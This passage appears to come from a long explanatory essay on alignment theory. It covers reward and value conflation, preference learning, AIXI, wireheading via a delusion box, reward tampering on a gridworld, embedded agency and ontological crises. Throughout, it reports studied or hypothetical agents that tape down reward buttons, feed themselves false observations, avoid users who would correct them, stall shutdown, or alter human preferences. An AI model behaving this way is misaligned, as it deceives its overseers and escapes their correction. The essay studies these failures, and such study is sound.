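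A proxy can go wrong in this way if it mixes reward with value. There is no discount here and the rewards never stop, so Marklund and colleagues measure value relative to the average. An agent at the concert receives 20 and uses up one step, which would otherwise have earned an average of 0.19. It is therefore 19.81 better off than an agent at home. An agent at the front of the queue receives −1 and then 20 over two steps, so it is 18.63 better off. The last row of this table is a proxy made of nine parts reward and one part value:

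| | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value, compared with the common state | 0 | 18.63 | 19.81 |
| 90% reward, 10% value | 0 | 0.96 | 19.98 |

The proxy is almost right about the concert, but it gives 0.96 for the queue, which is enough to keep the agent there. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if, after any change of scale and zero point, it equals

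(1 − β) × reward + β × value.

With these numbers, any β above about 0.06 makes the agent stay in the queue. Their first theorem is that for any degree of conflation, however small, the agent will do as badly as possible if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

A potential built from the same values would not cause this harm. It would reward the agent once for reaching the front of the queue, give it nothing extra for staying there and take the reward back if it went home. Marklund and colleagues cite a related 2024 study by W. Bradley Knox and colleagues of programs that mistake the "optimal advantage" of an action for its reward. The optimal advantage is how far an action falls short of the best one available, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. The corridor's totals of 0, −4 and −1.9 are advantages, and using them as rewards leaves the best policies unchanged.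 But Knox and colleagues also found that programs performed badly when their learned rewards only approximated the advantage.

It matters whether the reward for a means is given for making progress towards the goal or for being partway to it. Alice can value vegetables as a means without wanting to eat them for the rest of her life, because she would stop if they no longer helped. An assistant with a fixed reward for vegetables has no such reason to stop.

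### How choices between two options turn value into reward

Designers often ask people to compare short recordings of a program's behaviour, because this is easier than writing a reward function. A person sees two recordings and picks the better one, and a second program looks for a reward function that explains the choices. In a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues described in 2017, this program assumes that the person picks the first recording with probability

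1 / (1 + e^−d),

where d is the total reward in the first recording minus the total reward in the second. If the totals are equal, the probability is one half. If the first is higher by 1, the probability is about 73 per cent.

People's choices usually depend on more than what happens in the recording. Someone choosing between two cars thinks about how well each will age, and someone reading a menu may think about her health. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that a person judges a recording by the rewards along the way plus the value of the state in which it ends. The program that learns from her choices does not separate the two, and treats everything she cares about as reward.

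In the queue example, one recording might show an agent staying at home for a step and another might show it moving from home into the queue. The person almost always picks the second, because it leaves the agent 18.63 better off, so the program assigns the queue a reward 18.63 higher than home's. In another pair of recordings, the agent starts in the queue and either stays there or goes to the concert. The difference in value is only 1.19, so by the formula she picks the concert about 77 per cent of the time, and the program assigns the concert a reward only 1.19 higher than the queue's. Its proxy is now the middle row of the table, which doesn't reflect that queueing is unpleasant. Under this proxy, staying in the queue earns 18.63 a step and the full cycle earns about 0.38.

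Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in any environment if the person compares single steps from the same starting state, the comparisons link all the states and the program has unlimited data. In their three-state example, an agent trained on the resulting proxy stays at the instrumental goal whenever M exceeds a threshold, which is only about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. Longer recordings contain more of the rewards themselves, so the program learns a mixture of reward and value, and the first theorem shows that even a slight mixture can be enough to cause this failure.

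The proof does not require the person to be right about which states are valuable. If Alice believes that vegetables prevent colds, her choices will reflect that belief, and the assistant will learn it as part of what she wants. If she later saw evidence that vegetables don't prevent colds, she would change her mind about them, but the assistant's reward function would stay the same.

### How often this happens

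The theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble in environments where the agent cannot often revisit the high-reward states and can often visit some states that have high value but rewards well below average. They leave a general theorem to future work. They also say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

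The best evidence Marklund and colleagues cite from trained programs comes from video games. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key, and it can earn nothing more once it has completed the level. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. This fits the example closely, since there is no limit on how long the agent can stay on the ladder, but it can finish the level only once. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that the learned reward also valued nearly catching him. They treat that as a separate error.

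People also appear to reward means when they train an agent directly. Mark Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that people often used rewards and punishments to show how good an action was, rather than to pass on the reward that the action had earned. They showed that an agent which treated this feedback as earned reward could end up staying in worthless states.

Marklund and colleagues also describe an imaginary AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist an urge, such as handwashing, for a minute, then for longer and longer. A program that learned from pairs of therapy transcripts might come to value each short success for its own sake. A cured patient stops coming, which ends the rewards, so the program would earn the most reward by only ever asking for short delays. The company that sold the program would presumably notice and correct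 this, but the program might then come to value some other intermediate step.

The last example is a system whose users want it to shut down. Steps towards shutdown have a high value because they lead to shutdown. If the system learns to treat that value as reward, it has a reason to keep taking such steps and never finish. Bostrom argues that a machine would protect its existence because doing so helps with almost any goal, whereas this machine would stay on because it had mistaken progress towards shutdown for the goal.

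These last two cases are hypothetical. The Atari results show that the mistake can occur in trained systems, but they come from one set of experiments with older methods and don't measure how common it is. Outside the laboratory, many goals can also be achieved more often than going to a concert that happens once in a hundred steps.

Treating a means as an end is not always an error either. Researchers who study how evolution shapes rewards think animals' desires for food and play may have begun this way, because animals learn faster when rewarded for these things directly than when rewarded only for genetic success. Alice's liking for ice cream may have such an origin, but it would still be a terminal goal of hers, and an assistant that treated it only as a means of passing on her genes would be mistaken.

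### One set of choices and many possible goals

Everything so far assumes a known rule that connects Alice's choices with her goals. The assistant used the wrong rule, and a better one would have solved the problem. But people also make mistakes, follow habits and give in to temptation, so an observer has to work out both what Alice wants and how well she pursues it.

Many researchers do not address this difficulty. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) analysed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most relied on preferences instead of defining values. Smart and colleagues trace this to the economic theory of revealed preference, which holds that an observer can infer someone's goals from her behaviour.

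Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone does not determine goals. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner. The planner is whatever turns her goals into actions, including her biases and weaknesses. Formally, it maps a reward function to a policy. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot help.

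Suppose Alice eats vegetables at lunch and ice cream late at night. All of these pairs fit her behaviour perfectly:

| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To be healthy, although she also likes sweet things | Sensibly at lunch, but weakly when she is tired |
| Vegetables at lunch and ice cream at night | She always picks what she wants most |
| Ice cream at lunch and vegetables at night | She always picks what she wants least |
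| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed routine whatever she wants |
| To be ill, and to avoid sweet things | She reverses her goals, then chooses as in the first row |

In the second row, Alice perfectly maximises a reward function that gives 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, much like the one Shah used for the twitching robot. In the third row, she perfectly minimises the opposite reward. In the fourth row, she follows a routine that would produce the same behaviour whether she wanted nothing, wealth or world peace, which proves that any reward function is compatible with any policy.

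An assistant that chose the wrong row could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits Alice's behaviour makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

The choice of row also affects what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI system manipulates someone when it pushes her into situations where she pursues her own goals badly. If the first row is right, an advertiser's program that showed Alice ice cream only when she was tired would be manipulating her. If the second row is right, she never pursues her goals badly, so nothing the program does can count as manipulation in this sense.

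### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Most of these explanations look absurd, and one might try to rule them out by choosing the simplest explanation, much as scientists do when many theories fit the same observations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something.

Suppose the shortest program that describes everything Alice would do is a million characters long. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour must together take nearly that many, because one short instruction, to run the planner on the reward function, turns them into a description of her policy. The perfect maximiser comes close to this minimum, since its description consists of the policy and two short instructions, one to reward whatever the policy does and one to pick the action with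 the highest reward. The descriptions of the perfect minimiser and the fixed routine differ from it in length by only a few characters.

The sensible explanation in the first row is probably longer, because it has to separate Alice's mistakes from her wishes in every situation as well as produce her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals would have to include the size of the effect for each kind of goods and each person.

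Human judgements about such matters also vary. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's choices between gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An explanation that settles these questions one way contains information that is not in the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this but do not prove it. They cite as further evidence the long failure to find a simple rule for separating people's goals from their mistakes.

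The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of Alice is the single character 0, which would make it the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as picking the highest number from a list, have short descriptions. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but this requirement is mild.

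The last row of the table is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true. It is the first row with a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner, so the two descriptions are almost the same length. We therefore can't determine whether Alice wants to be healthy or ill by preferring the simpler description, even if the first row turns out to be the simplest of the sensible explanations.

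### Assumptions, new situations and direct questions

One reply is to assume that people are roughly rational. A common version treats them as noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. This excludes an Alice who always picks what she wants least. It also allows an occasional odd choice to be treated as a mistake, which a program designed to assume perfect choices would have to explain as a strange preference.

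A noisily rational model does less well with mistakes that people make regularly. If Alice eats ice cream on nine nights out of ten and vegetables on the tenth, the model will infer that she values the ice cream more, by about 2.2 units on the scale of the formula for pairs of recordings, even though she may have resolved every morning to stop. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore built models with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. If Alice asks a flatmate to hide the ice cream, such a model can explain the request as an attempt to guard against her own weakness. But it can account only for the biases its designers included.

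Designers who choose too narrow a model of human behaviour also risk being confidently wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a compromise where a program first assumes that people are noisily rational, then adjusts its planner to fit their systematic mistakes. They do not claim that this escapes their theorem. If it works, that is because the starting point excludes most of the absurd explanations.

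A second reply is to watch people in several environments. Adding a wall to the corridor revealed whether an agent wanted to be in C or was only passing through. Similarly, the assistant could offer Alice an ice cream as healthy as vegetables. If she switches to it, she was not eating vegetables for the taste. Armstrong and Mindermann accept Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's earlier result that an observer who sees a perfectly rational agent in enough environments can recover its reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains in general terms how combining tasks, or different kinds of data, reduces the ambiguity.

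This method has a limit when a reward may depend on both the state an agent leaves and the state it enters. Adding a potential to such a reward doesn't change the best policy in any environment, so no experiment on a rational agent's behaviour can show whether its reward function includes one. This hardly matters for an assistant, because it would follow the same policy with either reward function, provided it used the same discount.

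Imperfect agents pose a more serious problem. An Alice who wants to be ill but pursues the opposite of what she wants will respond to the healthy ice cream exactly as an Alice who wants to be healthy does, because her reversed goal and her reversed pursuit of it cancel out in every environment. New situations can help the assistant separate taste from health only if it already assumes that Alice tends to get what she wants.

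The assistant could also ask Alice what she wants, and for the vegetables at lunch her answer would probably settle the matter. In the formal argument, however, an answer is one more piece of behaviour. The observer already knows everything Alice would do, including what she would say, and the reversed Alice would give the same answers as the sensible one. To learn anything from an answer, the assistant has to assume that people usually know what they want and report it honestly.

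That assumption is reasonable but not always correct. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say about their own values, and that people don't notice some of their own biases. An assistant that took every answer as final could learn different goals from the same person on different days.

People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, people must share some assumptions that they did not learn by observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a small number of them, together with enough data, would let a machine make the same kind of judgments.

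Such assumptions easily rule out the possibility that Alice wants to be ill, but they are less help in interpreting why she eats ice cream at night. In the morning she may call it a lapse, and at midnight she may say that she would rather enjoy herself than live to be ninety. A model that takes the morning statement as her true preference can predict everything she says and does, and so can a model that takes the midnight one. An assistant deciding whether to keep ice cream in the freezer still needs a view about which statement to believe.

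## An agent that can alter its own reward signal, and goals located inside the world

Alice could spare her assistant much of this guesswork by pressing a button whenever she likes a meal, which would give the assistant a reward of 1 instead of 0. But the button is in her kitchen, and an assistant that can open the freezer can also tape the button down and receive a 1 whatever it cooks.

Whether an agent would alter its own reward signal depends on what it maximises. The most general model of a reward-seeking agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of intelligence.

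### AIXI's formula

AIXI deals with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it sends out an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, and this continues until a last cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simplified version of its rule for choosing an action. Here the brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

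| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | A computer program that might be the environment: given the agent's actions, it outputs observations and rewards |
| U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | U is a computer that can run any program, and this condition keeps only the programs whose output matches the history |
| 2^(−ℓ(q)) | The weight of program q, where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight |
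| rₖ + … + rₘ | The total reward from now until the last cycle |
| Σ(oₖrₖ), Σ(oₘrₘ) | Averages over everything the environment might send back in that cycle |
| max(aₘ) | Assumes that the agent will also choose the best action in later cycles |

Suppose one cycle is left and only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen. A 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. A 12-bit program gives 0 for left and 3 for right. The shorter program has four times the weight, so left scores 4 × 1 = 4 and right scores 1 × 3 = 3, and AIXI goes left. If the longer program gave 5 for going right, AIXI would go right.

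Goals and means are as separate in AIXI as in the corridor example. The sum of rewards is the utility function, the weighted programs are the world-model, and the alternating averages and maxima are the choice rule. No computer can carry out the calculation exactly, because it covers every possible program, but Hutter treats AIXI as a definition of the ideal rather than a program to run.

The formula also assumes that the agent is outside its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, and compare it to someone playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change the player. Similarly, the environment can send AIXI observations and rewards but cannot change how AIXI calculates. AIXI could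 not exist inside any of the environments it considers, because a program can compute each of them but no program can compute AIXI.

### When the signal is part of the world

Alice's button is on the environment's side of this division, so AIXI could learn how it works. Suppose Alice presses the button for eight out of ten well-cooked meals. While only Alice can reach the button, the same cooking is best for both "get as many presses as possible" and "please Alice". Once the assistant can reach it, taping the button down earns a reward of 1 per meal, while good cooking earns 0.8 on average, so the best action is different for each goal.

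This differs from rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, where the designer asks for the wrong thing from the start. The button measured Alice's pleasure correctly until the assistant tampered with it. For the assistant, pleasing Alice was a means of getting the button pressed, so it switches to the tape, just as the commuter switched from the train to a lift.

AIXI's formula does not count the tape as cheating, because it treats whatever number arrives as the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that an ordinary Markov decision process cannot show whether an agent is tampering with its reward function. The modeller also has to specify which part of the environment serves as the reward function and the conditions under which it works as intended.

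Researchers often call such tampering wireheading. In experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954, rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains through an electrode, and they kept pressing even when they needed food and sleep. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would also find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not train it to do what they wanted.

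### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked whether agents with other goals would do the same. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a short program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent sees only the result. At first the program changes nothing. They compared four agents modelled on AIXI, each with a different utility function.

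The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, even before it is certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and suppose it can average a reward of 0.8 per step without using it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Leaving it alone gives at most 0.8P + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward of 1 at every step in a world without the box. Using the box is therefore the better choice once P exceeds 5/6. If the average without using the box is r, the threshold is 1/(2 − r).

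The second agent seeks a goal that it can reach only once, and the value of reaching it halves with each step of delay. Ring and Orseau define the goal as a pattern in the agent's observations. If the goal is to see a finished cake, baking one might take ten steps, while the box could show the right images in three. Baking then has a value of 2⁻¹⁰, and using the box has a value of at least P × 2⁻³, where P is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. The agent therefore uses the box as soon as P exceeds 1/128.

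A prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input. It uses the box to send itself inputs that are trivial to predict, such as an endless string of zeros, and shuts out the real world, whose inputs it might predict incorrectly.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. Its utility rises as it rules out more hypotheses about its environment, and it can't rule out many by observing what it programmed the box to show. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version that already knows the true environment, and they expect similar behavior from a version that has to learn about its environment. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for general artificial intelligence. But avoiding the box isn't enough to make an agent useful. If Alice's assistant were a knowledge-seeking agent, it would learn something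 from a burnt dinner too, and its designers could not tell it to prefer an edible one.

Hutter thought AIXI would probably not "take drugs", his phrase for hacking its own reward, because it would die and lose its future rewards. He referred readers to Ring and Orseau, who also consider an agent whose code is stored in the world, where other things can change it. The reward-seeking agent needs the delusion box only to falsify its reward, so it can still watch for danger through its other observations. In a simplified case where the environment can replace the agent's code only with a program that does nothing useful, they argue that the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to survive. The risk of death gives it a reason to protect itself while it uses the box. Bostrom argues that survival is a means to almost any goal, but this agent puts all its effort into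 survival because the box already supplies its reward.

The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it has to replace its observations with its own predictions and then cannot see danger coming. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as informal arguments rather than theorems.

### Utility computed from a model of the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a fix that Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011. A reward-seeking agent judges a plan by predicting what its reward signal will show. Dewey's agent predicts what will happen and applies its utility function to that prediction. If it considers taping down the button, it predicts a taped button and a hungry Alice, which its utility function scores low. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that a capable reward-seeking agent works against one safeguard after another, whereas this change removes its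 motive to do so.

Whether the change is enough depends on the utility function's input. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has its own utility function, but it still uses the delusion box because that function depends only on observations. With Bill Hibbard's model-based utility functions, the agent infers the state of the world from its history of actions and observations, then assigns a utility to that state. If it has programmed the box to show a cake, it infers that the images are false and that no cake exists. It also has a reason to keep its senses accurate, since it needs to know when the cake is done.

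One objection is that this works only if the model is accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems than wireheading. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair answer about accuracy, but designers must also specify which part of the model represents "Alice is pleased". A separate problem is what utility should be defined on when the agent replaces its model.

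Even with a correct definition, an assistant could tamper with Alice herself. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that correctly looks to people to determine what they value. If a drug would make people want nothing except more of the drug, the agent may give it to them, because they would then be easier to satisfy. An assistant that wanted Alice to be pleased by her own standards could have a similar reason to lower them. To prevent this, its utility function would have to refer to her standards as they would be without its interference, and nobody has a general way to write that down.

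### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent may also be able to change the function that scores its plans. Everitt and colleagues study this on a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function they installed pays for rocks by mistake. If the agent crosses the square where its user stands, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares hold the settings for rocks and diamonds, and the agent can switch either setting between +1 and −1 by standing on its square. With one rock and one diamond, the rewards per step are:

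| In the goal area | Original settings | Corrected settings | Both set to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock only | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Diamond only | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary reward-seeking agent sets both the rock and diamond settings to +1 and collects everything, for a reward of 2 a step. It adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps, where Sₜ is the state at step t and Θₜ is the settings at that step. The fix is to add up R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead, where k is the present step. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite all their own code. Under the original settings, changing the diamond setting and collecting both objects scores 0 a step, while collecting the rock alone scores 1, so the agent has nothing to gain from changing the setting.

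But if the settings do change, the agent uses the new ones from then on. It might push rocks into the goal area one day and out the next, much as the woman who refused to kill reversed her plan between Monday and Tuesday. Everitt and colleagues consider two ways of dealing with this. An agent that foresees the reversal will try to prevent it, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. This protects its reward function from tampering, but also prevents the user from correcting the designers' mistake.

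The other agent plans as if it would control all its future actions and follow its present settings throughout. A change of settings therefore doesn't affect how it scores its plans, so it neither avoids the user nor touches the switches. On this grid it passes the user, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. But it would not have gone out of its way to be corrected, or protect its settings from an accident. Which agent is better depends on whether the designers worry more about accidents or about their own mistakes.

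Everitt and colleagues prove that this second agent has no incentive to influence its reward function under two assumptions. The reward function must not directly affect anything else in the world, and it must score only states of the world, not its own settings. The first assumption could fail if other agents could read the settings, because the agent might then change the settings to convince the others that it will cooperate. For the agent that foresees reversals, the result also requires that the settings carry no information about how the world will develop.

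Judging plans by the present reward function also doesn't solve the delusion box problem, because the agent can leave the function intact and feed it false observations. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's design would not stop an agent from using the box. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat tampering with the function and tampering with its inputs as separate problems that need separate safeguards.

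They also discuss agents that treat the user's corrections as evidence about what she wants. Such an agent visits the user as soon as possible. But it never observes the true reward, so designers have to tell it how her corrections relate to her wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer cannot learn this kind of assumption from behaviour alone. Another design uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed some harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Either agent might still value information enough to get it by unacceptable means, such as interrogating the user by force.

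### Alexei outside the game and Emmy inside the world

The discussion so far has placed the agent's reward and code inside the world without changing how the agent reasons about them. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the reasoning changes too. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei. Emmy is an embedded agent, and they list four ways she differs from him: she has no clearly defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else.

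The lack of a boundary between an agent and its world makes it hard to say what choosing means. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. If it knows enough about itself to be certain that it will take the $5, the standard formula for the expected utility of taking the $10 divides by zero, because it conditions on an event with probability 0.

Reasoning by logical proof has a stranger result. Consider an agent that knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would lead to. It takes the $5 if it can prove the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Otherwise it takes the $10. The argument has four steps:

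1. If the agent proves the sentence, it takes the $5.
2. The first half of the sentence is then true. The second half also counts as true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true.
3. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself.

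Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. It wants money and knows how much each note is worth. It goes wrong because its own choice is one of the facts it reasons about, so it can no longer treat the outcome as depending on a free choice. In the corridor, the utility function, the beliefs and the choice rule could each change separately, but here the choice rule fails because of what the agent believes about itself.

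Emmy's size causes a different problem. She cannot store even one complete description of a world that contains her, whereas AIXI starts with every possible environment and discards those that don't fit its observations. Emmy has to simplify, and she can do this by handing parts of a problem to subsystems with smaller goals. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a machine for building houses that creates a subsystem for building stairs. If the subsystem's only goal is to build stairs, it may build them even when they make the house worse. Alice's assistant made the same mistake when it valued vegetables for their own sake, but here the agent pursuing the end and the one pursuing the means are parts of the same machine.

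Emmy's goals are also stored in her body, and events can change or destroy them. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between an embedded agent keeping its goals over time and building a successor that shares them, because its future self is another part of the world it can influence. Emmy therefore needs means of keeping her goals as well as achieving them. AIXI has no such need, because its goal is part of a formula that nothing in its environment can change.

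*Embedded Agency* surveys unsolved problems and does not offer a replacement for AIXI. Its proof about the $5 note applies to one artificial design, and people manage to take the $10. The paper warns that engineers may be using the wrong basic concepts when they think about what an agent is, but it does not predict that real machines will fail in exactly these ways.

### Putting AIXI inside its world

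Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way to embed AIXI. Their "joint AIXI" predicts its own actions along with its observations and rewards, as if a single program produced them all. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail but had not proved it.

Wyeth and Hutter's test world is about as simple as possible. The agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. Joint AIXI gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted its actions well, even if they were worse at predicting its rewards. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some endless sequences of actions, Joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the rule.

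No computer program can generate such a sequence, and the proof in effect lets an adversary choose the actions. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would choose them itself. The failure also depends on how the agent handles hypotheses that may stop producing output, which can make the probabilities of what comes next add up to less than 1. If the agent rescales these probabilities to total 1, it eventually learns any environment that involves no chance and never ends, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with chance. Their theorems are about prediction, so they leave open what joint AIXI would do with a delusion box.

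A second paper, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function over histories. It proves that a best policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to its value. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

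They also have to assign a value to a history that stops, because some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. The stop could mean that the agent dies, or only that the hypothesis makes no further predictions. In the second case, a cautious agent might assume the worst possible rewards from then on. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 1/2ᵗ.

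| Policy | If the history ends in death | If the agent assumes the lowest reward (1) after the end |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 2/3 | 4/3 |

An agent avoids the risk if it treats the end as death, but takes it if it treats the end as a gap in its own knowledge. AIXI's usual formula adds up the rewards received before the end, which is equivalent to assigning death a reward of 0. A designer who chooses a utility function for an agent that can be destroyed has to decide explicitly how the agent should treat the end.

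General utility functions let designers apply Hibbard's repair, because a history includes the agent's actions and so records whether it programmed the delusion box. The repair isn't automatic, though, since all four of Ring and Orseau's agents have utility functions over histories and three use the box. Wyeth and Hutter show that AIXI can pursue a much wider range of goals, but the designer still has to work out which function of actions and observations represents Alice being pleased.

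In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), the agent forms beliefs about whole "universes", each containing both the agent and its surroundings. The agent's own actions can then be evidence about the rest of the universe, including other agents like itself.

This changes its choices in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two copies of a program each receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Under standard game theory, each should defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice as itself compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. This agent wants the same payoffs as one that defects, but it treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. Philosophers still disagree about whether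 it should.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if such agents give the true universe some probability from the start, they end up close to a state in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Whether they cooperate depends on those beliefs. The paper also constructs an ideal agent that gives the true universe some probability. The agent uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The oracle answers at random when any fixed answer would lead to a contradiction.

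Demski and Garrabrant had already noted that agents built on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power. Such an agent can include itself in its model of the world, but unlike Emmy, it does not have to fit its thinking into a small part of that world. It is also still a reinforcement learning agent. If Alice's assistant worked this way, it might correctly predict that it was about to tape down the button, but that prediction alone would give it no reason to stop.

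## A machine told to make diamonds, and what a utility function is a function of

Hibbard's model-based utility functions stop an agent from settling for false images of a cake, because they assign utility to the state of the world that the agent infers. But the agent describes that state in terms of its current model, which a capable agent will sometimes replace with a better one. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it had vast computing power. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define. *Ontology identification*, an entry on the same problem, measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms.

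Suppose the machine's first model treats atoms as the smallest things, and its utility function counts the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. The machine then discovers that atoms have parts. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, or perhaps only quantum fields, and has no entry for "carbon atom", so the old utility function has nothing to count. The machine also learns that some carbon atoms have six neutrons while others have seven or eight, and its utility function doesn't specify whether they all count.

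Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two difficulties for the designers. First, they may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of. They can define a carbon atom by its six protons, but then they have to define a proton, and so on down to particles that physicists may not have discovered yet. Second, even if they know exactly what a diamond is, they may not know how to find one in a model that the machine has built for itself.

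In the corridor, learning about a wall changed the best policy but not the goal. The formal picture relies on this independence when it keeps the utility function separate from the world-model. But the two have to use the same concepts, and the machine's discovery changes those concepts.

### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and things that a model contains. He points out that AIXI never has such a crisis, because its goal depends only on its inputs, which keep the same form whatever it learns. He finds that solution unsatisfactory because people who build a machine usually care about what it does to the world.

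His own method translates states of the new model into states of the old one. If U gives each old state a utility and φ maps each new state to an old one, then the utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)). When no single old state fits, φ can give several with a probability for each, and the agent takes the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc tests this on a corridor of his own. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five cells. To find φ, de Blanc looks for the translation that lets each model predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. This also requires a second mapping, from old states to new ones. A computer started from random mappings and improved them in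 small steps. The best of ten runs gave this result:

| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
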